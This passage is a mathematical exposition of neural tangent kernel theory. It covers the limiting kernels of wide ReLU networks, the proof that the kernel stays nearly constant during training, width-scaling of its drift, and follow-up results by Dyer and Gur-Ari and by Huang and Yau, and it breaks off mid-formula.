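$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]=\frac{\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x)\,\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x',x')}}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)]=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

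These expectations are half the arc-cosine kernels of order 1 and order 0 that Cho and Saul (2011) define in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*. Their definition includes an extra factor of 2, which makes the order-1 kernel of an input with itself equal to its squared length. *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) also notes the need to halve their formulas.

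For a network with one hidden layer ($L=2$), inputs on the unit circle ($n_0=2$), and $\beta=0.1$, the starting kernel is $\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')=\tfrac{1}{n_0}\,x\cdot x'+\beta^2=\tfrac12\,x\cdot x'+0.01$.

For an input with itself, $\Sigma^{(1)}=0.51$ and $\theta=0$. ReLU keeps half of the mean square, so $\Sigma^{(2)}=0.255+0.01=0.265$. A neuron is active half of the time, so $\dot\Sigma^{(2)}=0.5$. The limiting kernel is

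$$\Theta_\infty^{(2)}(x,x)=0.51\times0.5+0.265=0.52.$$

For two perpendicular inputs, $\Sigma^{(1)}=0.01$, which comes entirely from the bias. The correlation is $0.01/0.51\approx0.0196$ and $\theta\approx1.5512$, or about 88.9 degrees. The common bias makes the preactivations slightly less perpendicular than the inputs. The formulas give $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]\approx0.0837$ and $\dot\Sigma^{(2)}\approx0.2531$, so

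$$\Theta_\infty^{(2)}(x,x')\approx0.01\times0.2531+0.0837+0.01\approx0.0962.$$

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) expands the same formulas for small correlations $\rho$, because high-dimensional inputs are often nearly perpendicular. To second order, the bracket $\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta$ is $1+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\rho+\tfrac12\rho^2\approx1.0310$. Multiplying by $0.51/(2\pi)\approx0.0812$ gives 0.0837, which agrees with the earlier value.

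The limiting kernel is about $-0.011$ for opposite inputs $x$ and $-x$, so a gradient step that raises the output at $x$ slightly lowers it at $-x$.

How close does a random network come to these values? With $n$ hidden neurons, output weights $a_j$ and preactivations $u_j$ and $v_j$ at the two inputs, the empirical kernel is

$$\Theta^{(2)}(x,x')=\beta^2+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big[\sigma(u_j)\,\sigma(v_j)+a_j^2\,\sigma'(u_j)\,\sigma'(v_j)\,\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')\Big].$$

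The terms of the sum are independent, so the kernel's standard deviation is a single term's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Its mean equals the limiting kernel at every width.

When the two inputs are the same, a single term is $0.51\,(g^2+a^2)$ if $g>0$ and zero otherwise, where $g$ and $a$ are independent standard normal variables. Its mean is 0.51. Its mean square is $0.51^2\times\tfrac12\times8$, because $(g^2+a^2)^2$ has mean $3+2+3=8$. The variance is therefore $3\times0.51^2$, and the standard deviation is about 0.883. For different inputs, the mean square of $\sigma(u)\sigma(v)$ also requires the arc-cosine kernel of order 2, which Cho and Saul give as well. For perpendicular inputs, the standard deviation of a single term is about 0.250.

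| Pair of inputs | $\Sigma^{(1)}$ | $\dot\Sigma^{(2)}$ | $\Sigma^{(2)}$ | Limiting kernel | Typical deviation, width 100 | Typical deviation, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.265 | 0.520 | 0.088 | 0.0088 |
| Perpendicular | 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Opposite | −0.49 | 0.045 | 0.011 | −0.011 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

At width 100, the kernel of an input with itself typically differs from its limit by 17%, and the kernel of two perpendicular inputs by 26%. At width 10,000, the errors are 1.7% and 2.6%. It would take about 29,000 neurons to reduce the typical error for an input with itself to 1%.

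At width 100, the kernel of a random network for opposite inputs is quite often positive, even though its limit is negative. Only 4.5% of neurons are active on both inputs, so the part of the kernel that comes from the input weights depends on four or five neurons. The typical deviation from the limit is larger than the magnitude of the limit.

If the network has a second output, the kernel entry linking the two outputs converges to zero as the width $n$ grows. When both inputs are the same, the entry's typical size is $0.51/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.036 at width 100 and 0.0036 at width 10,000. So in a narrow network, an error in one output still slightly changes the other during training.

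Jacot and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same inputs and the same $\beta$ but a network of depth 4, which has three hidden layers. After two more steps of the recursion, the limiting kernel is 0.28 for an input with itself and 0.093 for perpendicular inputs. From the bottom up, the four layers of parameters contribute about 0.064, 0.066, 0.071 and 0.081 to the 0.28, so no single layer dominates. Jacot and colleagues drew ten random networks at width 500 and ten at width 10,000 and plotted their kernels around the circle. The kernels of the wider networks were smoother and varied less from draw to draw, while the average kernel was nearly the same at both widths.

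## Why the kernel stays constant during training

At initialization, the kernel is close to its limit because it averages over many nearly independent neurons. Training adjusts all of those neurons using the same data, so independence alone is no longer enough to keep the average near its limit. Jacot and colleagues prove Theorem 2 by showing that, in a wide network, fitting the data changes each hidden neuron so little that the average hardly changes.

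The proof is again by induction on depth. A network of depth 1 has the kernel $\Sigma^{(1)}$, which does not depend on the parameters, so training cannot change it. For the induction step, the first $L$ layers of a network of depth $L+1$ form a smaller network whose outputs are the preactivations $\tilde\alpha^{(L)}$.

### The training direction of the smaller network

The induction hypothesis is Theorem 2 for the smaller network. To use it, we need to know in which direction that network trains. Its parameters $\tilde\theta_p$ affect the output only through $\tilde\alpha^{(L)}$, so the chain rule gives

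$$\frac{d\tilde\theta_p}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^{n_L}\frac{\partial\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_j(x_i)}{\partial\tilde\theta_p}\,d'_{t,j}(x_i),\qquad d'_{t,j}(x)=\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_j(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_L}}\sum_k W^{(L)}_{kj}\,d_{t,k}(x).$$

This is the flow of a network with $n_L$ outputs and training direction $d'_t$. If the output at $x$ has to rise, training pushes neurons with positive outgoing weights up and those with negative outgoing weights down, each in proportion to its slope at $x$.

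The direction $d'_t$ contains the weights $W^{(L)}$, which are training at the same time, so it is not the gradient of any fixed loss on the smaller network. Theorem 2 can still serve as its own induction hypothesis because it allows arbitrary training directions. A version restricted to gradient descent on a fixed loss could not.

Each entry of $d'_t$ has size $1/\sqrt{n_L}$, but there are $n_L$ entries, so its overall length is of order one. More precisely, if $c$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma$,

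$$\lVert d'_t\rVert\le c\,\Big\lVert\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_L}}W^{(L)}(t)\Big\rVert_{op}\lVert d_t\rVert,$$

where the operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Theorem 2 assumes that the integral of $\lVert d_t\rVert$ stays bounded. If the operator norm stays bounded as well, so does the integral of $\lVert d'_t\rVert$, and the induction hypothesis applies.

### Bounding all layers at once

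Jacot and colleagues' Lemma 1 supplies the missing bound. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, for every $\ell=1,\dots,L$,

$$\sup_{t\in[0,T]}\Big\lVert\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\big(W^{(\ell)}(t)-W^{(\ell)}(0)\big)\Big\rVert_{op}\to 0$$

in probability, as $n_1,\dots,n_L$ go to infinity one after another.

The difficulty is that the layers depend on each other. How fast the weights of one layer move depends on the activations below them and on the training direction from above, and both depend on weights that are moving too. The proof therefore bounds all the layers together. Set $d^{(L+1)}_t=d_t$ and pass the direction back one layer at a time, so that $d^{(L)}_t$ is the $d'_t$ above and $d^{(1)}_t$ belongs to the first hidden layer. Then

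$$\frac{d}{dt}W^{(\ell)}_{kj}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\,\frac1N\sum_i d^{(\ell+1)}_{t,k}(x_i)\,\alpha^{(\ell)}_j(x_i),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\tilde\alpha^{(\ell)}(x)=\frac1N\sum_i\Theta^{(\ell)}_t(x,x_i)\,d^{(\ell)}_t(x_i),$$

where $\Theta^{(\ell)}_t$ is the empirical kernel of the subnetwork that ends at layer $\ell$.

Write $w^{(\ell)}$ for the operator norm of $W^{(\ell)}/\sqrt{n_\ell}$ and $a^{(\ell)}$ for the root-mean-square activation in layer $\ell$, taken over its neurons and the training inputs. Now collect everything in one quantity:

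$$A(t)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[a^{(\ell)}(0)+w^{(\ell)}(0)+\tfrac{c}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\big\lVert\tilde\alpha^{(\ell)}(t)-\tilde\alpha^{(\ell)}(0)\big\rVert+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\big\lVert W^{(\ell)}(t)-W^{(\ell)}(0)\big\rVert_{op}\Big].$$

The first two terms are the initial norms of the activations and weights, and the last two are the distances they have moved, which are zero at $t=0$. A norm cannot exceed its initial value plus the distance moved, so $A(t)$ is an upper bound for every $a^{(\ell)}(t)$ and $w^{(\ell)}(t)$.

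Each ingredient of the two flow equations has a bound in terms of these norms. Passing the direction back through a layer multiplies its length by at most $c\,w^{(\ell)}$. For the kernels of the subnetworks,

$$\lVert\Theta^{(\ell+1)}\rVert_{op}\le c^2\big(w^{(\ell)}\big)^2\lVert\Theta^{(\ell)}\rVert_{op}+\big(a^{(\ell)}\big)^2+\beta^2.$$

Both kinds of movement in $A(t)$ also have a factor of $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$ in front. Putting the bounds together gives

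$$\frac{dA}{dt}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}\,Q\big(A(t)\big)\,\lVert d_t\rVert,$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest hidden width and $Q$ is a polynomial with positive coefficients. The polynomial depends on the depth, $c$, $\beta$ and the data, but not on the widths. Counting factors, its degree is at most $2L-1$ for $L$ hidden layers: 1 for one hidden layer, 3 for two and 5 for three.

The last step is Grönwall's inequality. If a quantity grows no faster than some function of itself, it stays below the solution of the differential equation in which it grows exactly that fast. In the usual version the function is linear and the bound is an exponential. Here the function is a polynomial, whose solutions can become infinite in finite time, so Jacot and colleagues use a nonlinear version. To see what it gives, suppose $Q(A)\le K A^q$ with $q>1$, and let $S=\int_0^T\lVert d_t\rVert\,dt$ be the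 total push. Solving the equation gives

$$A(t)\le\Big[A(0)^{1-q}-\frac{(q-1)\,K\,S}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}\Big]^{-1/(q-1)}$$

as long as the bracket is positive. In a narrow network the bracket may reach zero before time $T$, and then the inequality is useless. For a fixed $S$, however, the subtracted term disappears as the widths grow, and the bound tends to $A(0)$. The movements in $A(t)$ must then vanish, which proves Lemma 1, and they do so at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. The inequality does not cover unlimited training time, in which $S$ might grow without bound.

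### A slip in the appendix

The argument requires $A(0)$ to be bounded. The scaled weight norms $w^{(\ell)}(0)$ tend to 1, not to 0 as Jacot and colleagues write to establish this bound.

The matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ has $n_{\ell+1}$ rows, each with $n_\ell$ independent standard normal entries. The square of $w^{(\ell)}(0)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\tfrac{1}{n_\ell}W^{(\ell)}(W^{(\ell)})^{T}$, whose entries are averages of $n_\ell$ products. As $n_\ell$ goes to infinity with $n_{\ell+1}$ fixed, the diagonal entries tend to 1 and the others to 0 by the law of large numbers. Therefore $\tfrac{1}{n_\ell}W^{(\ell)}(W^{(\ell)})^{T}$ tends to the identity, and $w^{(\ell)}(0)$ tends to 1.

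A limit of 0 would also contradict Theorem 1. The training direction would vanish as it passed down through the layers, and the lower layers would contribute nothing to the kernel.

The slip does not affect the proof, which only needs $w^{(\ell)}(0)$ to be bounded, and it is still bounded if its limit is 1. The starting activations are also bounded, since the square of $a^{(\ell)}(0)$ tends to the average of $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x_i,x_i)-\beta^2$ over the training inputs.

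The order of the limits matters more in this step. For large finite matrices, $w^{(\ell)}(0)$ is about $1+\sqrt{n_{\ell+1}/n_\ell}$. This is 2 when neighbouring layers are equally wide, but it grows without bound if the ratio $n_{\ell+1}/n_\ell$ does. Sending $n_1$ to infinity first, then $n_2$, and so on excludes that case.

### From small movements to a nearly constant kernel

Given Lemma 1, the induction step can treat the full network's kernel term by term. The last layer contributes $\beta^2$, which is constant, and the average of $\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)\,\alpha^{(L)}_i(x')$ over the $n_L$ neurons. Each activation changes by about $1/\sqrt{n_L}$, so each summand, with its factor of $1/n_L$, changes by about $n_L^{-3/2}$. Even if all $n_L$ summands changed in the same direction, their total would change by only about $1/\sqrt{n_L}$.

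The lower layers contribute a double sum over pairs of neurons, as at initialization. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller network's kernel stays at its limit throughout $[0,T]$, so the terms that pair two different neurons vanish again. The remaining terms equal $\Theta^{(L)}_\infty(x,x')$ times the average over neurons $i$ of $W^{(L)}_{ki}\,W^{(L)}_{k'i}\,\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)\big)\,\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x')\big)$.

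The weights in this average move by about $1/\sqrt{n_L}$ each. For the slopes, the proof uses the second derivative for the first and only time. If $|\sigma''|\le b$, then

$$\big|\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(t)\big)-\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(0)\big)\big|\le b\,\big|\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(t)-\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(0)\big|,$$

so a slope can't change much unless the preactivation does. The whole average therefore changes by at most order $1/\sqrt{n_L}$, and the induction is complete.

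Jacot and colleagues are a little quick here. They cite the bound on $A(t)$ for the movement of each single preactivation, but $A(t)$ controls only the root mean square over a layer, and a few neurons with large weights could in principle move much further than the rest. The root mean square is enough, however. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for one output and one input,

$$\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_i W_i^2\,\big|\sigma'_i(t)-\sigma'_i(0)\big|\le b\,\Big(\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_i W_i^4\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_i\big(\tilde\alpha_i(t)-\tilde\alpha_i(0)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

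With the initial weights, the first root tends to $\sqrt3$ because the fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3. $A(t)$ controls the second root, which is of order $1/\sqrt{n_L}$.

Theorem 2, including its conditions on $\sigma$ and the training direction, has the same wording in the 2018 conference proceedings as in the main text of the 2020 revision. Jacot and colleagues give the proof in an appendix, which is missing from the proceedings file but included in the revision.

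### How the output changes when the neurons barely do

If every hidden neuron's change vanishes, it seems odd that the output can still move by a fixed amount to fit a label. With one hidden layer the sizes are easy to follow. Take the network $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(h_j)$ with $h_j=w_j\cdot x$, and let $D_i=\int_0^t d_s(x_i)\,ds$ be the total push at training input $x_i$. To leading order, training changes the output weight and the preactivation of neuron $j$ by

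$$\delta a_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i)\,D_i,\qquad \delta h_j=\frac{a_j}{\sqrt n}\,\frac1N\sum_i\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\;x\cdot x_i\,D_i.$$

Both are of order $1/\sqrt n$. The output changes by

$$\delta f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n\big[\sigma(h_j)\,\delta a_j+a_j\,\sigma'(h_j)\,\delta h_j\big].$$

The preactivation change $\delta h_j$ contains a factor of $a_j$, and the output multiplies it by $a_j$ again, so the product contains $a_j^2$, which is never negative. When the output has to rise, the preactivation of a neuron with a negative output weight falls, which raises the output.

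The initial output is a sum of $n$ terms of size $1/\sqrt n$ with random signs. Most of them cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt n\times 1/\sqrt n=1$. The change in the output is a sum of $n$ smaller terms, of size $1/n$, but their average is nonzero, so they add up to about $n\times 1/n=1$.

In a deeper network with hidden layers of equal width $n$, each weight between two hidden layers changes even less. Its derivative has one factor of $1/\sqrt n$ from the scaling and another from the training direction, so the weight moves by about $1/n$. A neuron in the next layer receives $n$ such changes, which add up in the same way and shift its preactivation by about $n\times\tfrac1n\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}=1/\sqrt n$.

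| Quantity | Size at initialization | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from the input or to the output | $1$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Weight between two hidden layers | $1$ | $1/n$ |
| Preactivation of a hidden neuron | $1$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Length of the whole parameter vector | $\sqrt n$ with one hidden layer, $n$ with more | $1$ |
| Output | $1$ | $1$ |

The entry for the parameter vector follows from the kernel. With one training input, the parameters move at speed $\sqrt{\Theta_t(x,x)}\,|d_t(x)|$, which does not depend on the number of parameters. The vector therefore travels a distance of order one, while its initial norm grows as the network widens.

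In the infinite-width limit, the change in the hidden activations during training vanishes, so the hidden layers do not learn representations of the data. Jacot and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive, because researchers generally assume that hidden layers learn good representations. The preactivations of the hidden layers keep the same Gaussian distribution, with covariance $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, throughout training. The lower layers still contribute to learning through the collective effect of many tiny changes. Under other scalings of the weights, hidden representations do change in the limit.

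### Why the drift is usually of order $1/n$

The $1/\sqrt n$ bound on the kernel's change allows for the worst case, in which the changes of all neurons add up. They add up in the output, but in the kernel they mostly cancel. With one hidden layer, the kernel is the average over neurons of $\sigma(h_j)\,\sigma(h'_j)+a_j^2\,\sigma'(h_j)\,\sigma'(h'_j)\;x\cdot x'$, where $h'_j=w_j\cdot x'$. To first order, training changes each neuron's term in three ways:

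- The activations change by $\sigma'(h_j)\,\delta h_j$, which is proportional to $a_j$.
- The squared output weight changes by $2a_j\,\delta a_j$. Since $\delta a_j$ does not contain $a_j$, this is also proportional to $a_j$.
- The slopes change by $\sigma''(h_j)\,\delta h_j$, and multiplying by the $a_j^2$ in front gives $a_j^3$.

All three changes flip sign when $a_j$ does. An output weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so these changes have mean zero. Each has size $1/\sqrt n$, so their average over $n$ neurons has a random error of size $1/\sqrt n\times 1/\sqrt n=1/n$. The pushes $D_i$ depend on the initial output, and so slightly on every $a_j$, but this only adds another term of order $1/n$. The second-order changes generally do not cancel, but they are already of size $1/n$ for each neuron, so they also contribute $1/n$.

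A linear activation function allows an exact calculation. Take $\sigma(u)=u$ and a single training input $x$ of length 1. Then $\Theta=\tfrac1n\sum_j(h_j^2+a_j^2)$ at that input, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\Theta\,d_t,\qquad\frac{d\Theta}{dt}=\frac{4f}{n}\,d_t.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating yields

$$\Theta_t^2=\Theta_0^2+\frac4n\big(f_t^2-f_0^2\big).$$

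For every random draw and any width, the kernel grows when the output grows in size and shrinks when the output shrinks, by an amount of order $1/n$ in both cases. Suppose the output starts at 0 and has to reach 1. The limiting kernel at $x$ is 2.

| Width | Change in the output | Typical change in a hidden preactivation | Kernel's change during training | Typical distance from the limit at initialization |
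|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The kernel's drift during training falls like $1/n$ in the width $n$, while its error from random initialization falls only like $1/\sqrt n$. The initialization error is about 20 times the drift at width 100 and about 200 times at width 10,000, so in a wide network most of the difference between the empirical and limiting kernels is there before training starts.

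### Counting powers of the width

*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) gives a general rule for such cancellations in deep networks. Dyer and Gur-Ari borrowed it from theoretical physics, where physicists use Feynman diagrams to organize averages over Gaussian variables. The rule applies to what they call correlation functions, which are averages of products of outputs and derivatives of outputs over the random initial parameters. In these products, each parameter index appears in two derivatives and is summed over.

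To find how a correlation function scales with width, draw a point for each of its $m$ factors and connect two points if their factors share a summed index. The points then fall into connected clusters. If $n_e$ clusters have an even number of points and $n_o$ an odd number, the correlation function is at most of order $n^s$ with

$$s=n_e+\frac{n_o}{2}-\frac m2.$$

The average kernel has two factors in one cluster, so $s=1-1=0$ and it stays of order one. With $\partial_p$ for the derivative with respect to the parameter $\theta_p$, its rate of change at initialization is a sum of terms of the form

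$$\sum_{p,q}\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_p\partial_q f(x_1)\;\partial_p f(x_2)\;\partial_q f(x_i)\;f(x_i)\big].$$

The first three factors form one cluster and the last forms its own, so $s=0+1-2=-1$ and the rate is of order $1/n$. The labels do not contribute to this average because each label multiplies a product of three factors, whose sign flips when all the output weights change sign.

The rule is a conjecture in general, but Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for deep linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal. For other cases they relied on experiments with three hidden layers, at widths from 128 to 8,192 and with 1,000 random initializations each. The fitted exponents for the rate of change above were $-0.98$ for linear networks, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for tanh. When the weights were drawn uniformly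 from $+1$ and $-1$ instead of from a normal distribution, the exponents were $-1.02$, $-1.01$ and $-0.97$, in the same order.

The rule gives only an upper bound. For one of the six correlation functions tested, the bound was $1/n$, but the linear and ReLU networks scaled close to $1/n^2$, and only the tanh network reached $1/n$.

Getting from the initial rate of change to a finite training time takes a further argument. Under the conjecture, all higher time derivatives of the average kernel at initialization are also of order $1/n$. Dyer and Gur-Ari then assume that the kernel is analytic in time, meaning that its Taylor series reproduces it, and that the series and the limit of large width may change places. The result is

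$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Theta_t-\Theta_0\big]=O(1/n)\quad\text{for any fixed }t,$$

with all hidden widths growing together. They derive the same order for stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps on random batches of data. To test the prediction, they trained networks of several widths on two classes of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per class and 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 1.0. They tracked one randomly chosen entry of the kernel matrix, averaged over 100 initializations, and its deviation from the initial value fitted $1/n$ well. A follow-up, *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), extends the diagrams to networks with convolutional and skip connections.

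### A hierarchy of kernels

The result of Dyer and Gur-Ari is about the average over initializations. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, proved a bound for almost every individual network. Just as the kernel determines how the outputs change, a function of three inputs determines how the kernel changes, a function of four inputs determines how that function changes, and so on. Writing $K^{(2)}_t=\Theta_t$, they obtain for squared error and every $r\ge2$

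$$\frac{d}{dt}K^{(r)}_t(x_1,\dots,x_r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N K^{(r+1)}_t(x_1,\dots,x_r,x_i)\,d_t(x_i).$$

They call this infinite system the neural tangent hierarchy. Dyer and Gur-Ari use the same equations and note the overlap. In the linear example, the next three members are $K^{(3)}=4f/n$, $K^{(4)}=4\Theta/n$ and $K^{(5)}=16f/n^2$. The members shrink by a factor of order $n$ every two steps, and the odd ones change sign when the output $f$ does.

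Huang and Yau prove that deep networks follow this pattern. At initialization, with hidden layers of equal width $n$,

$$\Big\lVert K^{(r)}_0-\frac{\mathfrak{K}^{(r)}}{n^{r/2-1}}\Big\rVert_\infty\lesssim\frac{(\ln n)^{C}}{n^{(r-1)/2}},$$

where $\mathfrak{K}^{(r)}$ is deterministic, does not depend on the width, and is zero for odd $r$. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor, and the norm is the largest absolute value over the training inputs. For $r=3$ the deterministic part is missing, so $K^{(3)}_0$ is of order $1/n$ up to logarithms, where the general scaling $n^{1-r/2}$ would have allowed $1/\sqrt n$. This is the same cancellation of odd terms as in the network with one hidden layer. Since $K^{(4)}$ is also of order $1/n$, the third kernel grows by at most about $t/n$ in time $t$. The resulting bound on the neural tangent kernel is

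$$\Big\lVert\frac{d\Theta_t}{dt}\Big\rVert_\infty\lesssim\frac{(1+t)(\ln n)^{C}}{n}\qquad\text{for}\qquad 0\le t\le\frac{n^{p/(2(p+1))}}{(\ln n)^{C'}}.$$

The theorem's conclusion holds with probability at least $1-e^{-n^{c}}$ for some constant $c>0$. The activation function must have bounded derivatives of every order from 1 to $2p+1$, so a larger $p$ requires more smoothness. The training inputs must have lengths between two positive bounds, and any $2p+1$ or fewer of them must be linearly independent by a fixed margin. The networks have a fixed depth and no biases, and they train by gradient flow.

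Integrating the bound gives a total change of at most about $(t+t^2/2)/n$, again up to logarithms. The time window grows with width, almost like $\sqrt n$ when $p$ is large, whereas $T$ is fixed in Theorem 2. Near the end of the window, $t^2/n$ is no longer small, so the bound would not show that the kernel stays nearly constant for much longer.

The hierarchy also describes the drift itself. Huang and Yau cut it off by holding $K^{(p)}$ at its initial value, for an even $p$, and show that the outputs of the truncated system differ from those of the network by at most about

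$$\frac{(1+t)\,t^{p-1}\sqrt N}{n^{p/2}}\,\min\Big\{t,\frac N\lambda\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. The error is the root of the summed squares over the training inputs, and the time must also stay below about $\sqrt{\lambda n/N}$. For $p=2$ the truncated system is training with the kernel frozen at its initial value, and the error is of order $1/n$. Higher values of $p$ let the kernel move and reduce the error further.

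### The case of ReLU

ReLU satisfies neither the smoothness condition of Theorem 2 nor that of Huang and Yau. A common substitute is softplus, $\ln(1+e^{mu})/m$, which is smooth and approaches ReLU as $m$ grows. Huang and Yau note that their theorem covers softplus for every $m$. The theorem does not extend to ReLU, because the second derivative of softplus reaches $m/4$ at zero, so the constants in the bounds grow without limit as $m$ increases.

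Most of Jacot and colleagues' proof does not need smoothness. Lemma 1 uses only the Lipschitz constant, so ReLU neurons also move by about $1/\sqrt n$. But the inequality for the slopes fails, because a ReLU neuron's slope jumps between 0 and 1 when its preactivation crosses zero, however small the movement.

Few preactivations can cross zero, though. To do so, a preactivation must start within about $1/\sqrt n$ of zero, and since the preactivations are roughly normal, only a fraction of about $1/\sqrt n$ do. Each crossing changes one term of the average by order one, so the kernel changes by about $1/\sqrt n$ in total, which still vanishes as $n$ grows. Proofs for ReLU networks of finite width make this argument rigorous. Jacot and colleagues were therefore right to remark that the smoothness conditions do not seem strictly necessary.

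The faster $1/n$ rate is less certain. Consider one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, trained on a single input of length 1, where the limiting kernel is 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1. For active neurons with negative output weights, the input to the ReLU decreases during training. If it reaches zero, the ReLU's slope becomes 0 and the neuron stops training. Neurons whose ReLU input starts below zero also have slope 0 and never change, so none become active to replace those that stop.

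A neuron with output weight $a_j<0$ drops out if it starts between 0 and about $|a_j|/\sqrt n$, and the kernel loses about $a_j^2/n$. Averaging over the normal distributions of $a_j$ and $h_j$ gives an expected total loss of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty a^3\,\frac{e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,da=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt n}.$$

At width 10,000, about 16 neurons become inactive and the kernel falls by 0.0032. The smooth drift of the remaining neurons adds only 0.0002. With more training inputs, part of the change in a neuron's preactivation at one input comes from training on the others. That part continues after the preactivation falls below zero, as long as the neuron is active on those other inputs. The effects of neurons switching on and off then tend to cancel, and the overall effect may be much weaker.

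This is compatible with the exponent of $-1.03$ that Dyer and Gur-Ari measured for ReLU. That exponent describes derivatives at initialization, and derivatives computed neuron by neuron leave out the jump in ReLU's slope at zero. Using them to infer how the kernel changes over a finite time assumes that the kernel is analytic in time, which is not true for a ReLU network.

### Kernels of trained networks

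Jacot and colleagues used ReLU in all their experiments, which therefore test the theorem slightly outside its stated conditions. In the most direct test, they trained the depth-4 networks whose initial kernels they had plotted around the unit circle, ten of width 500 and ten of width 10,000. The target was the function $x_1x_2$, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained each network for 200 gradient steps on squared error at a learning rate of 1.0.

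After training, the kernels of the narrower networks had visibly grown, an effect Jacot and colleagues call inflation, while the kernels at width 10,000 stayed almost fixed. This agrees with the theorem but gives little information about how quickly the drift shrinks with width. Going from 500 to 10,000 neurons should reduce the drift by a factor of 20 if it scales as $1/n$ and by about 4.5 if it scales as $1/\sqrt n$, but Jacot and colleagues published only curves, without measurements of the change. They also don't explain why the kernels grew rather than shrank. In the linear example, the kernel inflates whenever the output grows in size during training, and something similar may be happening here.

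A second experiment tests a consequence of a constant kernel. If the initial error is proportional to one eigenvector of the kernel matrix, the outputs should move to their target in a straight line, because that component decays and no other appears. Jacot and colleagues took 512 MNIST digits and set the target to the network's own initial outputs plus half of the second eigenvector. They trained two networks at each of three widths (100, 1,000 and 10,000) until time 4,000, when the error should have fallen to about 1.3% of its initial size. Wider networks followed the straight line more closely.

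The narrower networks also reduced the error faster than the wider ones, which surprised Jacot and colleagues. They suggest that the kernel's inflation was the cause, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. They add that the comparison could turn out differently if measured in steps, because a wide network's kernel is more stable and should in principle tolerate a larger learning rate.

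In a third experiment, they fitted networks to four points on the unit circle for 1,000 steps, with ten initializations each at widths 50 and 1,000. The spread of the trained functions was close to the Gaussian distribution that the limiting kernel predicts, even at width 50. This is weaker evidence for a constant kernel than the other two experiments, because four points are easy to fit and the comparison covers only the functions at the end of training.

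## How wide the layers must be, and in what order they grow

Jacot and colleagues prove both theorems only for a sequential limit, in which the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another, although the main text of their 2018 paper states the theorems without specifying an order. They add that the results could in principle extend to any limit in which the narrowest hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, but they don't prove this.

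A sequential limit makes the first hidden layer infinitely wider than the second, and the second infinitely wider than the third, whereas the hidden layers of most real networks have similar widths. Eilers and colleagues therefore classify limit theorems by the growth schedules they cover. A theorem is strong if it holds for every schedule in which all widths keep growing, and weak if it holds for at least one. Some theorems fall in between and cover widths that grow in proportion to each other. The Gaussian process limit of Matthews and colleagues is strong, while Eilers and colleagues classify both theorems of Jacot and colleagues as weak.

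### What a joint limit adds at initialization

The difficulty is in the double sum over pairs of neurons from the induction step. Let the last hidden layer have $n$ neurons with outgoing weights $W_i$, and let $s_i$ and $s'_i$ be their slopes at the inputs $x$ and $x'$. The pairs of different neurons contribute

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i\ne j}W_i\,W_j\;s_i\,s'_j\;\Theta^{(L)}_{ij}(x,x')$$

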